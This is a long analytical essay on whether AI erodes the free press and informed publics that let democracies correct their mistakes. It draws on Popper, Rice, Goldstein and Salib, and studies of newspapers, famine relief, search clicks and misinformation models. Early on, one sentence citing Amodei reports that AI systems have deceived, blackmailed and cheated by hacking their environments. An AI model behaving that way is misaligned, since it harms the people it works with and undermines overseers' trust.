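# Does AI Weaken the Free Press and Informed Publics That Help Democracies Correct Their Mistakes?

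## What is the claim that democracies correct their mistakes better, and why is it applied to AI?

The democratic error-correction advantage is the claim that democracies notice and fix serious mistakes made by those in power sooner and more often than autocracies do. In a free country, journalists, researchers and opposition parties look for the government's mistakes, and voters can dismiss a government that refuses to fix them. The idea is much older than artificial intelligence, but in the past few years politicians and scholars have applied it to AI. They argue that advanced AI will go wrong in ways nobody can foresee, so the countries that build it first should be the ones best at finding mistakes and changing course. This argument relies on the press, open research, public debate, polls and petitions to carry facts to the public and opinion to officials, and AI is now changing all of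 these channels.

Condoleezza Rice, the former US Secretary of State who directs the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, made this argument in *The future of emerging technologies*, a November 2025 episode of a Stanford Engineering podcast. She granted that the race to develop AI would bring mistakes, but said "I would rather have those mistakes take place in a democracy", where there would be congressional hearings and investigative reporting. She said China would hide the problem and lie about it, as she says it did with COVID. She concluded that the United States should "run hard and run fast", with light regulation.

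She had made the same case in July 2024, on a panel transcribed in Aspen Security Forum's *Democratic Resilience in the Age of AI* (2024). She asked the audience to imagine Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union winning the nuclear race, and added whistleblowers to her list of people who would speak up in Washington but stay silent in Beijing. At an event for financial executives in 2026, according to Funds Society (2026), she put more weight on uncertainty, arguing that AI should develop in an open society because nobody will ever be able to predict all the problems it creates.

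Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is short:

1. Advanced AI will produce serious mistakes that nobody foresees.
2. Democracies expose and fix such mistakes sooner than autocracies do.
3. So democracies should lead in developing AI.

Few people who work on AI would dispute the prediction of unforeseen mistakes. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the dangers of AI, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists behaviors that developers have already seen in AI systems, including deception, blackmail and cheating by hacking the software environments they work in. He describes training a model to follow instructions as more an art than a science.

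The conclusion depends on further assumptions. A democracy that corrects its mistakes well could still do worse overall if the race made it careless, because it would make more of them. Correction also helps only with mistakes that leave someone able to correct them. Rice addresses neither point, though both are reasons to care how fast a democracy can correct itself as well as whether it can.

Rice's argument depends mostly on the claim that democracies expose and fix mistakes sooner, which holds only if reporters, hearings and whistleblowers have working information channels. A hearing happens because a member of Congress has learned something alarming and expects voters to mind if nobody looks into it. A whistleblower needs an outlet that will check the documents and readers who will believe them. Without these channels, the country would still have its constitution and elections, but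 it would be much less able to expose and fix its mistakes.

Rice's Aspen panel spent its first half on this problem. The moderator relayed an unnamed government official's estimate that only 20 to 30 percent of the people who received a piece of disinformation ever got the correction. Rice replied that the first thing people hear is what sticks. She recalled a story, false by her account, that American soldiers had flushed a Koran down a toilet; it spread across the Middle East while officials in Washington were still checking it. She also cautioned against overstating the problem, since in her view technology aggravates divisions more than it causes them, and she called public skepticism a defense against manipulation. A few minutes later she cited the openness of American debate as the reason for American leadership, and nobody on the panel connected this to the earlier discussion. The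 two points are compatible, since a democracy could be slow to correct a falsehood and still be quicker than a dictatorship. But the official's estimate, though secondhand, suggests that corrections may reach few of the people who need them, even in a country that is trying.

### Popper and the removal of bad rulers

The philosophical source of the argument is Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper worked on the book around the outbreak of the Second World War and counted it as part of his "war effort", according to Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He wanted citizens and institutions to expose policies to criticism, as scientists do with their theories. He therefore favored gradual reform, which he called piecemeal social engineering, in which reformers make a limited change, watch what happens, and undo it if it goes badly. His case against grand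 plans also supports the premise about unforeseen mistakes. He argued that nobody can predict the general course of history, because what people do depends partly on what they know, and nobody can know today what people will discover later.

Popper (1988) restated the political side of the theory in *From the archives*, an article for *The Economist* that the magazine later republished. He thought that philosophers, who since Plato had asked who should rule, should instead ask how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. His answer was a constitution that lets a majority dismiss the government. He considered this the best procedure anyone had invented so far, though he did not claim that the majority would always or even usually be right.

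Popper wrote that people who have lived under a government and felt the effects of its policies have at least some qualification to judge it, so his voters do not need to be well informed in the ordinary sense. A damaged press therefore weakens his version of the claim less than Rice's, because people will still notice that they have lost their jobs. But they also need to know whom to blame. Popper disliked proportional representation because it produces coalitions in which no party is clearly responsible for the result, so election day stops being what he called a "Day of Judgment". AI could blur responsibility in a similar way. If a company builds a faulty system, a government agency buys it and a legislature declines to regulate it, a voter who feels the harm may not know which of them to punish.

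The historian Yuval Noah Harari applied the idea to AI in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks. He describes democracies as networks with strong self-correcting mechanisms, such as elections, courts and a free press, and dictatorships as centralized networks that lack them. Science has such mechanisms too, since researchers win credit by showing that earlier researchers were wrong. Harari is less confident than Rice about what follows. He sees democracy as a conversation among citizens, and he worries that machines able to join the conversation could wreck it.

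### The defense in *Liberalism Forever*

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the fullest recent defense of this claim, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that markets and democratic government are the best institutions for steering through transformative AI and the far future beyond it. As part of their case, they say that Marx saw real dangers in early industrial capitalism but was wrong to predict a crisis because liberal institutions found responses, above all the welfare state, that nobody could have described in advance.

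Goldstein and Salib start their account of error correction from Popper. Elections remove bad rulers peacefully, and losers accept defeat because they expect another chance, so every policy is provisional. Goldstein and Salib argue that error correction needs only voters who can tell that things are going badly and vote the incumbents out, not voters who can pick the best policy beforehand. This is their answer to the familiar objection that voters are "rationally ignorant" because one vote almost never decides an election, so it makes little sense to spend much time studying policy. They add that democracies can change their own procedures, through constitutional amendments or new voting systems, and so can fix faults in the process as well as in its results.

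They then argue that all this will matter more in the future, because the range of possible paths will widen and any policy chosen in advance will be more likely to be wrong. Technology may also make bad policies easier to entrench, for example under a dictator who lives for a very long time.

Goldstein and Salib do not ask how voters find out that things are going badly. Voters can notice some mistakes without the press. They would feel mass unemployment from AI themselves, and Goldstein and Salib expect them to demand redistribution because they "do not want to starve". But the public will not feel a dangerous near miss inside an AI laboratory, a secret surveillance program, or a model that gives slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients. Somebody has to find and publish evidence of these mistakes before voters can judge them.

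The paper comes close to the question in two places. In a passage on moral progress, Goldstein and Salib say that open exchange will favor progress if it tends toward truth rather than toward whatever ideas spread best, but they don't examine whether it does. Elsewhere they assume that new technologies will improve people's knowledge and predictions so broadly that democracy will contribute less to good judgment. Anyone who thinks AI will damage public knowledge rejects that assumption.

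They do see a threat to the vote. AIs are cheap to copy, so if each AI had one vote, whoever bought the most computing power could buy the election. They propose remedies such as capping the share of votes that AIs may cast. They do not apply this concern to the debate before a vote, where AI copies can already take part without having the right to vote. However, their subject is the far future, and they say that liberal institutions may need radical updating.

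### Other reasons for wanting democracies to lead

Much talk of democratic leadership in AI lacks an argument of this kind. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on a House hearing about why American AI must lead, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that most speakers assumed winning was what mattered without any working model of why. The error-correction argument, whatever its faults, includes a mechanism that people can test.

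Two other serious arguments name different mechanisms. Amodei's argument is about repression and conquest. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. Powerful AI would remove that limit through autonomous weapons, surveillance of everyone's communications, and propaganda tailored to each person over months or years. If one autocracy also gained a decisive lead over other countries, the result could be a worldwide dictatorship. On this view, democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves, and the argument hardly depends on how good they are at admitting mistakes.

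Anthropic's own policy paper, *2028* (2026), also warns of automated repression. It argues that whichever political systems build the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for its use, and that elected governments should have that responsibility. The closest it comes to Rice's argument is a comparison of disclosure, in which it reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI laboratories published any safety evaluation results in 2025. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with those laboratories and wants tighter limits on their access to chips. The paper also names "resilience", meaning political stability through the economic transition, as one of four fronts in the competition with China. It says good policymaking will be a critical advantage in this period but does not develop the point.

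The distinction matters because damage to information channels weakens some of these arguments more than others. A democracy with a failing press could still field drones against an invader, so the argument from defense would largely hold. The argument from rules would suffer more, since a misinformed public is unlikely to get good rules from its government. Amodei's argument depends on correction indirectly. He warns that democracies might turn AI tools on their own citizens, notes that the safeguards against this are already eroding in some of them, and wants firm legal limits, which require somebody to notice when a government crosses them. Rice's argument depends entirely on correction.

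### The five steps of correction

Breaking correction into steps helps show where AI could interfere. Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to screen disability benefit claims, and the system wrongly rejects thousands of people.

1. Someone notices the mistake. A caseworker, a lawyer or a researcher sees that the rejections make no sense, and has the time and the access to find out why.
2. Someone publishes it, in a newspaper, a court filing, a journal or a report by a watchdog group.
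3. Enough people believe it. They come across the story, accept that the documents are genuine, and connect the harm to the agency's decision.
4. Officials hear their demand, through letters, polls, protests or the prospect of losing an election, and can tell that it comes from real people.
5. Officials change course. They withdraw the system and repay the claimants, or voters replace them with people who will.

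The sequence can succeed no more often than its weakest step, and moderate damage to several steps adds up quickly. If each of the five steps independently succeeded nine times in ten, the whole sequence would succeed about 59 times in a hundred. At eight times in ten, the figure falls to about 33. These numbers are only an illustration, and real societies are less fragile than this calculation implies. A story that is ignored at first may catch on months later. A judge can order an agency to stop without any change in public opinion, and an honest official who spots a problem can fix it directly. Autocracies have honest officials too, so the democratic advantage comes mainly from the public route, along with independent courts and elections.

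The computer scientist Neil Lawrence was early to voice the worry that AI will damage this route. *The Open Society and its AI* (2024) compares technology companies to Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who casts a spell he cannot control. In the poem, the master comes home and restores order. Lawrence's master is Popper's open society, with its lawyers, accountants and civil servants who patiently fix what goes wrong, but the apprentice's spell has already robbed the master of his powers. Lawrence gives little evidence for this analogy beyond a few cases, such as Facebook's part in spreading misinformation during the 2016 US election. He still thinks AI tools that write code could help those professions regain control.

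His objection can be made stronger. Whatever record democracies have of correcting mistakes comes from a time when people did the reporting, wrote the letters to officials and made the arguments, and when convincing fake recordings were hard to make. AI changes each of those conditions. It may take income from the newsrooms that uncover mistakes, let wrongdoers dismiss real evidence as fake, put a few companies' systems between the public and its sources, and fill officials' inboxes with opinions that nobody holds. AI, the technology whose mistakes most need correcting, would then also weaken the means of correcting them, so the two failures would tend to occur together. The harm would also be partly hidden, because a society relies largely on its press and public debate to learn that they are failing.

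Leading in AI may bring this on faster. Anthropic counts domestic adoption among its four fronts and urges democracies to speed it up, and a country that does so puts AI into its newsrooms, search engines and government offices sooner than a country that lags. This would not refute Rice's claim if the damage were small, if democracies repaired it in time, or if autocracies suffered as much. Her claim is a comparison, so a democracy that had become worse at correcting itself could still be better at it than China.

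## How much do a free press and an informed public contribute to correcting mistakes?

Nearly all the evidence that democracies are better at correcting their mistakes comes from research on subjects other than AI. Economists and political scientists have compared how officials handled floods, budgets and the interests of their voters in places with a strong press and places with a weak one. Only the evidence on famine compares democracies with dictatorships. The other studies compare parts of a single democracy, so they can show that newspapers help a democracy correct itself, but not how much worse a dictatorship would do.

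### Famine and relief in India

No substantial famine has ever occurred in a country with a democratic government and a relatively free press, as the economist Amartya Sen (1998) wrote in *Insurance Against Famine*. Famines have struck colonies, ancient kingdoms, one-party states and modern dictatorships. Sen's explanation is that famines are easy to prevent if a government makes a serious effort, and that a government facing elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers has to make one. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) quotes this explanation and disputes it.

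*The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) compares India's famine record before and after independence. After 1880 the British administration wrote famine codes that told local officials to watch for falling harvests and rising food prices, and to respond with food and public works. Major famines still occurred in 1896–97, 1899–1900 and 1943. After independence in 1947, elected state governments took over relief under rules derived from those codes, the regional press expanded, and India has had no major famine since. China had neither elections nor a free press, and its famine of 1958–61 killed between 16.5 and 29.5 million people, according to estimates the paper cites. The timing alone cannot prove that elections and newspapers made the difference, because much else changed in India at independence and the 1943 famine happened in wartime.

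Myhrvold-Hanssen objects that Bihar, a poor state in northern India, had a famine in 1966–67 while it had an elected government and a free press. Historians disagree about how many people died, and the famine contradicts Sen's rule only if enough died to make it "substantial". A defender of the rule can always call a doubtful case small, so the rule depends heavily on what counts as substantial.

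Sen recognized that the rule covers only one kind of failure. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths exceeded the toll of China's famine every eight years or so. Starving crowds make the news, but malnutrition that kills a few more children in every village each year rarely does. If the press works this way in general, it will help most with sudden and visible mistakes.

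Sen's evidence concerns whole political systems, so it cannot separate newspapers from elections, or either of them from good railways. Besley and Burgess tried to isolate the newspapers. They began with a model in which some politicians always help people in a disaster, some never do, and some help only if it will get them re-elected. Voters cannot watch politicians at work. They learn about the help by receiving it or by reading about it. The politician in office wins the next election if

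γσs + (1 − γ)v > ½

Here γ is the share of the population that is vulnerable to disasters, σ is turnout among those people, s is the share of them who have learned that the government helped, and v is the share of everyone else who support the incumbent for ideological reasons. A more active press raises s for any given amount of help, so a politician who cares only about re-election has more reason to act. If v is so high or so low that the incumbent is certain to win or lose, extra help doesn't affect the result, so the press gives that politician no reason to provide it.

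They tested the model on 16 major Indian states from 1958 to 1992. They compared each state with itself over time, so permanent differences between states could not produce the result, and they adjusted for changes that affected the whole country in a given year. A 1 percent rise in newspaper circulation went with a 2.4 percent rise in the food that states distributed and a 5.5 percent rise in spending on disaster relief. A state's income made no difference.

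Besley and Burgess also measured how states responded to falls in food production, which is closer to error correction. A 10 percent fall led to a 1 percent increase in food distribution in a state with median newspaper circulation, and a 2.28 percent increase in a state at the 75th percentile.

Education could explain these results, since newspaper readers may be better educated and more demanding. Besley and Burgess addressed this by splitting circulation by language. The effect came entirely from papers in regional languages, which cover local events and reach the people who need relief. English and Hindi papers had no effect, although education should have raised their circulation too.

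Besley and Burgess also used newspaper ownership as an instrument, meaning something that affects circulation but should not otherwise affect relief. Papers owned by political parties sold fewer copies, perhaps because readers trusted them less. When Besley and Burgess used only the part of circulation that ownership could predict, the estimated effect of newspapers grew. This method fails if party-owned papers are a sign of a different kind of politics, which might affect relief directly. The estimates are also so large that applying them to a doubling of circulation would give implausible results, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

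### Local newspapers and the conduct of officials

Outside disasters, it is harder to tell whether newspapers influence politicians, because reporters may write more about politicians who are already busy and interesting. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg 2008; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2010) addresses this problem using the geography of newspaper markets and congressional districts in the United States. A newspaper sells in the area around its home city, while population rules and political bargaining determine district borders, so the two overlap more or less haphazardly.

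In the north of one Missouri district, for example, people mostly read the *St. Joseph News-Press*, which had 93 percent of its readers in the district and therefore a good reason to write about the local member of Congress. People in the south read the *Kansas City Star*, which had only 18 percent of its readers in the district. Snyder and Strömberg call this match between a paper's readership and a district "congruence" and measured it from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the readers of the local papers live in the district.

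Moving from 0 to 1 had these effects:

- Newspapers published about 50 percent more articles about the representative.
- The share of voters who could name a candidate rose by about 30 percentage points, roughly the difference between people with a grade-school education and people with some college.
- Representatives appeared 46 percent more often as witnesses at congressional hearings, which is one way to ask for money and projects for their district.
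- The gap between Democratic and Republican voting records shrank by about 25 percent.
- Federal spending per person was about 10 percent higher.

Voters in well-covered districts knew no more than others about their senators or about which party controlled the House, so they were probably not just more interested in politics. A closer match between television markets and districts made no difference to whether voters could name a candidate.

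These figures compare the extremes of congruence. Its standard deviation across districts was 0.24, so a more typical difference between districts would produce about a quarter of each effect. When Snyder and Strömberg looked only at counties where redistricting changed coverage, the effect on spending dropped to 3 to 5 percent and was only weakly significant. The choice of outcomes matters more for error correction, because a representative who brings home more federal money has not corrected a mistake, and another district may have lost that money. The study is good evidence that coverage informs voters and that politicians respond to it, but weaker evidence that anyone finds and fixes serious mistakes.

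*Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures* (Myers, 2025) applied the same method to all 98 partisan state legislative chambers from 2000 to 2022, using nearly a million articles from 272 newspapers. Legislators who received more coverage sponsored more bills, missed fewer votes and took positions closer to those of the median voter in their district. With more coverage, moderate candidates also gained more votes for their moderation.

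Both studies found that coverage makes incumbents harder to beat. In the House, their gain was about one percentage point. This complicates Popper's view that democracy works by letting people dismiss bad rulers. A benign explanation is that closely watched politicians behave better and deserve to keep their seats. A more troubling one is that voters favor names they know, since Snyder and Strömberg found that coverage taught voters the incumbent's name far more often than the challenger's.

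Newspaper closures provide a more direct test, because they show what happens when local governments get less scrutiny. *Financing dies in darkness* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) studied what American local governments pay to borrow. Local investors buy most of these bonds, and they want a higher return if they think a government is wasteful or hard to judge. After a newspaper closed, yields on new bonds rose by 5.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Yields rose by 10.6 basis points on bonds repaid from the income of a single project, where money is easier to misuse. An increase of 10 basis points adds about $650,000 to the cost of an average $65 million bond issue over ten years.

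A declining town might lose both its newspaper and its credit rating, so Gao and colleagues checked in three ways that the closures themselves were responsible:

1. They matched each county that lost a paper with a neighboring county of similar population that still had one. Yields rose by 7.3 basis points more in the county that had lost its paper.
2. They compared counties that had few newspapers with counties that had many. A closure raised yields by 10.3 basis points where there were few papers and had no significant effect where there were many.
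3. They used the spread of Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, which took advertising income from newspapers for reasons unrelated to local government. Its arrival raised the chance of a closure by about 10 percentage points, and the closures it caused raised yields by 4 to 6 basis points.

After a newspaper closed, government employees' share of the county's wages also rose by 1.3 percentage points, and deficits grew by about $53 per resident. Officials more often sold bonds through private negotiation, which usually costs more than competitive bidding. The effect of a closure was about as large in states with heavy internet use as in states with little, which suggests that websites had not replaced the lost reporting. The harm is small compared with a famine, but it recurs, and few residents would notice it without a reporter.

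Companies also behaved worse after local newspapers closed. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) found that violations at local facilities of publicly listed firms rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent. They report that neither the local economy, the amount of fraud already in the area nor the condition of the firms explains the increase. Penalties rose much more than violations, so the offenses may have become more serious. The data include only violations that came to light, so the true increase would be larger if newspapers also helped uncover offenses.

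Having a local newspaper does not guarantee scrutiny. Gao and colleagues cite research on a DuPont plant that released C8, a toxic chemical. Local news outlets played the story down because they did not want to antagonize the company, the largest employer in the area. Gao and colleagues think coverage of local governments avoids this problem because governments buy little advertising.

### Misplaced blame and stories that change nothing

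The American political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt that voters make good use of the facts they get. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they argue that voters punish governments for bad times without working out whether the government was responsible. Their best-known example is a series of shark attacks that killed four people off New Jersey in July 1916. That November, President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the beach counties was about three percentage points lower than expected from the results in the rest of the state. They also found that voters punish the president's party for droughts and floods, and judge the economy mostly by the last few months before an election.

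This is a serious problem for Goldstein and Salib's defense of democracy, which requires only that voters notice when things are going badly. Achen and Bartels agree that voters notice. But if a government can lose office over shark attacks, losing office is a poor sign that it made a mistake, and politicians have less reason to avoid mistakes when elections depend so much on luck. A government that caused a slow disaster could also survive if the months before the election happened to be good.

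The shark result is disputed. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) examined fatal shark attacks across American history and found no consistent effect on presidential elections. The weather evidence is harder to dismiss, but it does not show that voters ignore what governments do. Shawn Cole, Andrew Healy and Eric Werker (2012) found that voters in India punish the ruling party for bad rainfall, as Achen and Bartels would predict, but punish it less when it responds vigorously with relief. Voters seemed to consider only the year before the election, however. Their blame is therefore partly misplaced, but it depends enough on what governments do to give politicians a reason to act. Besley and Burgess found a similar pattern among state governments, which distributed about 15 percent more food in election and pre-election years.

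Accurate reporting can also fail to change policy. In Besley and Burgess's model, this happens when an incumbent's seat is safe. It also happens when readers have no way to act together. Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, argue that much of American politics has become a spectacle in which people consume and express outrage but belong to no organization that could turn it into a demand. A scandal may then reach millions of people without changing the policy.

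Public anger may matter less than people assume, even when a story succeeds. Fay Lomax Cook and colleagues (1983) randomly assigned people to watch or not watch a television investigation of fraud in home health care. Viewers came to see the issue as more important, and so did government officials. But Cook and colleagues concluded that the policy changes that followed came from journalists working with government staff, not from the shift in public opinion. In the welfare example, this would mean that a reporter's findings went straight to a legislative committee, which made the agency repay the claimants before most voters had heard of the problem.

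### How many people have to be informed?

Democracies would almost never correct their mistakes if doing so required most people to be well informed. The traditional view is that democracy needs citizens who follow public affairs and understand the main issues, but surveys have rarely found such a public. In the surveys that Snyder and Strömberg used, which cover 1982 to 2004, only 31 percent of respondents could name a House candidate in their district without help, though 92 percent could pick the incumbent's name from a list. Even so, representatives worked harder for their districts where newspapers covered them closely.

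In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways Congress can supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, members of Congress inspect the agencies' work themselves to look for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine what an agency does, complain, and seek a remedy, and members step in when somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members sensibly prefer fire alarms, which take little of their time and direct their attention to problems voters care about. Congress could therefore look idle while still supervising the agencies.

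Michael Schudson, a historian of the press, extended the idea to citizens in *The Good Citizen* (1998), where he proposed the "monitorial citizen". He compared such citizens to parents at a swimming pool, who seem to be doing nothing but are ready to jump in if a child is in trouble. The political scientist John Zaller (2003) applied this to journalism and argued that news should work like a burglar alarm, quiet most of the time but loud when something needs urgent attention. On this account, a society needs a few people who watch closely, an alarm that others believe, and enough people who will respond.

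The evidence on newspapers fits this account fairly well. Gao and colleagues found that a closure did little harm where other papers remained and considerable harm where few did, which suggests that the harm depends on whether anyone is still watching. In Besley and Burgess's model, news only has to reach enough people to swing a close election. The papers that mattered in India were those that reached the people who needed relief.

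Farrell and Han add that the people who respond need to be organized. They describe a dispute over the formula that decides which American patients receive donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donor families joined it, and after about a decade the participants reached a compromise that most of them could accept. Most Americans probably never heard about the dispute, but the small group that settled it had a strong interest in the result and kept meeting until they had one.

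If the fire-alarm account is right, public confusion does less damage than it seems to. A scandal could still be corrected while many people held false beliefs about it, as long as reporters found the facts and a court, a committee or an organized group acted on them. Losing reporters would be more dangerous, because perhaps nobody else would do their work. Losing trust in warnings would be too, because people who cannot tell a serious warning from a false one may sensibly ignore both.

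A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that people hear 12 alarms about government misconduct in a year, of which 10 are genuine. Someone who believes every alarm will be right about 83 percent of the time. If the number of false alarms then rises from 2 to 40, that person will be right only 20 percent of the time, even though reporters have uncovered as much misconduct as before. The communication scholar Lance Bennett (2003) made a related point long before generative AI, replying to Zaller that the news already raised too many alarms, often about problems that were exaggerated or did not exist.

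The account also has gaps that matter for AI. A fire alarm works only if someone notices the problem. A near miss inside an AI laboratory may have no victims to report it, so its discovery would depend on an insider or an official inspection, which is closer to a police patrol. Slow harms are also hard to turn into alarms, as malnutrition in India showed.

A small group cannot always correct a mistake on its own. A court or a committee can fix a faulty benefits system, but voters have to remove a government that refuses to change course, and a large majority may have to agree before a legislature will regulate a popular and profitable industry. When a correction depends on that many people, a widespread false belief can block it even after reporters have published the truth.

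## Does AI reduce the reporting that uncovers mistakes?

Investigations rarely earn newspapers as much as they cost, so newspapers fund them with income from other content, such as match reports, recipes and weather forecasts. This content attracts visitors, who bring in advertising income and may later subscribe. AI search summaries threaten this income because they answer many routine questions on the search page, which gives readers less reason to visit newspapers' sites. Newspapers then earn less and may employ fewer reporters to look for misconduct. The summaries still depend on reporting, since AI systems cannot summarize information that nobody has obtained, such as an unleaked memo.

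Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, trace the problem to news being a public good. People who read an investigation tell their friends about it, so no publisher collects its full value, and society gets too little reporting even without AI. Advertising was a "peculiar, but workable" solution until online platforms took readers' attention, partly by using the publishers' own reporting. AI firms now do the same more thoroughly. Copyright payments could compensate publishers for the use of their reporting, but they would not bring back readers who prefer to ask a chatbot.

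### A model of true and false news

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet built a mathematical model to work out when this damage becomes serious. In the model, producers such as newspapers, broadcasters and websites can each publish true information, false information or both. A share of consumers, ω, recognize falsehoods without effort and ignore them, while the rest cannot tell true from false. All consumers spend more time on news when there is more of it, though each extra item adds less time than the one before. They divide this time among producers according to how much each one publishes.

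Producers earn advertising money in proportion to the time that consumers spend with them directly. Consumers spend a share λ of their time with AI intermediaries instead, meaning chatbots or AI search summaries that stand between people and the sources they draw on, so producers earn money only on the remaining 1 − λ. A producer that publishes T true items and F false ones pays

(c/ε) × (T + θF)^ε

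Here c sets the general cost of producing information, and ε is greater than 1, so each extra item costs more than the last. The parameter θ is the cost of a false item as a fraction of the cost of a true one, and it is always below 1 because lies need no research.

Whether anyone publishes lies depends on both the readers and the cost. If all consumers value news equally, every producer keeps to the truth as long as

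ω + θ > 1

If 70 percent of consumers can recognize a lie, lying does not pay when a lie costs more than 30 percent as much to produce as the truth. If AI reduced that cost to 20 percent, lies would make up about two-thirds of new information, with the settings Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet chose for their diagrams. The change is abrupt because producers can all switch to whatever is most profitable.

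While lying does not pay, the amount of true information that producers publish is

T = [(1 − λ)V/c]^(1/(ε − σ))

V is the average value that consumers place on new information, and σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly their reading time responds to the amount of news. T falls whenever λ rises, whatever the other values are. AI could affect true reporting in three other ways, but the results for those need more assumptions.

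| What AI changes | Effect on true reporting | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| People visit producers less (λ rises) | Always falls | Producers live on direct visits |
| Information becomes easier to process and share | Could rise or fall | Whether reporting becomes cheaper faster than news loses its value |
| Lies become cheaper compared with truth (θ falls) | Falls once lying pays | Some readers cannot spot lies, and liars lose no reputation |
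| Readers become worse at spotting lies (ω falls) | Falls once lying pays | AI helps liars more than it helps readers |

Easier sharing has an uncertain effect on reporting. Readers value fresh news less if everyone else will have it within minutes, but AI also makes news cheaper to produce. In one example, consumers are better off at first because AI gives them access to more of what society already knows. Producers then cut back, the total stock of information shrinks, and consumers end up knowing less than they did before AI. A survey taken soon after AI arrived would have shown only the initial improvement.

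Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet presume that AI makes readers worse at spotting lies, but they are not certain because readers can also use AI to check claims. They are more confident that AI makes lies easier to produce, and some evidence suggests the same. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) cites earlier research that found AI-altered text on mainstream news sites and more of it on sites known for misinformation.

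The worst case in the model is what Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call an information collapse. Reporters build on earlier reporting, so gathering news becomes very expensive when little of it exists. If the stock of information falls below a threshold, producers cannot afford to rebuild it and it shrinks toward zero. With the settings used for the diagrams, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the long-run stock by about a fifth, and the stock collapses once λ passes about 0.5. Those settings do not describe any real country, but they show how a steady loss of visits could cause years of mild decline and then a sudden collapse. Restoring the visits afterward might not revive the reporting.

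Better AI would make this outcome more likely. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet note that chatbots' mistakes currently protect publishers, because people who cannot fully trust an answer still look up the source.

The model leaves out several things that could protect reporting. One is subscriptions, since a news outlet with loyal subscribers loses less when casual visitors disappear. Another is reputation, although the paper cites a field experiment in which worry about AI-generated misinformation lowered people's trust in news generally but increased demand for the most trusted outlets. The model also omits public broadcasters and nonprofit newsrooms, which depend much less on advertising. A single dominant AI company might even restrain itself to keep its news sources in business, though competing companies might each leave that to the others.

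### Errors that AI systems learn back

Fewer reporters would also mean less checking of what everyone else says. This matters more if AI systems train on text that earlier AI systems helped to shape. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) models this loop by tracking the average error in what people believe and the error in what AI tells them.

In each round, people take a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from one another. Sharing among people multiplies their errors by α, which exceeds 1 if, say, a platform promotes false stories. Checking and forgetting then remove a share δ of all errors. A regulator or developer may also filter out a share κ of the AI's errors before they reach anyone. Finally, the AI retrains, and its own error moves toward the average error in society. All errors eventually fade if

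(1 − δ) × [α(1 − μ) + μ(1 − κ)] < 1

If the left side is greater than 1, errors grow from round to round, however small they start. The speed of retraining does not affect whether they grow.

Bos and Bosi's own condition does not support their conclusion that a society whose errors would fade without AI needs stronger filtering as it relies more on AI. Errors fade without AI when α(1 − δ) is below 1, and the left side of the condition then stays below 1 at every level of AI use, even with no filter. The AI only passes on errors that it learned from society, and people check those errors too.

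AI can still upset the balance by reducing checking, which Bos and Bosi treat separately. They assume that people check less when AI output is more common and less accurate, because checking becomes harder and less rewarding. Suppose that sharing magnifies errors by 20 percent and checking removes 25 percent of them. If people get 30 percent of their information from unfiltered AI, the left side is about 0.86 and errors fade. If checking then removes only 10 percent, the left side rises to about 1.03 and errors grow. A filter that caught a tenth of the AI's errors would be just enough to keep errors from growing.

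Professional reporters do much of a society's checking, so losing newsrooms could lower δ in the same way. Bos and Bosi do not estimate any of these quantities from data, so their model cannot show whether real societies are near the tipping point. It also leaves out new errors that AI systems generate, which would keep some error in circulation even when the condition holds.

### What happens to clicks

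In May 2024, Google made AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, a standard feature for American users. Studies have consistently found that they reduce visits to other websites, but estimates of the size of the reduction vary.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18 percent of their searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an Overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26 percent of pages with an Overview and 16 percent of pages without one.

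Google tends to show summaries for longer queries and questions, and people might click less on those searches anyway. The gap in clicks remained when Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the form of the query and each person's habits, but they do not claim that the summaries caused it. They collected the search pages in April, some weeks after the searches, so some may have changed.

An experiment removed most of these doubts. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, paid 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension hid AI Overviews from a randomly chosen group, moving the other results up so that the pages looked normal, and left everyone else's search pages unchanged. Google produced a summary for about 42 percent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary made 0.38 clicks on ordinary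 results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose summaries were hidden, so the summaries reduced clicks by 38 percent. On searches without a summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. In a later abstract, Agarwal (2026) reports a reduction of 39.8 percent.

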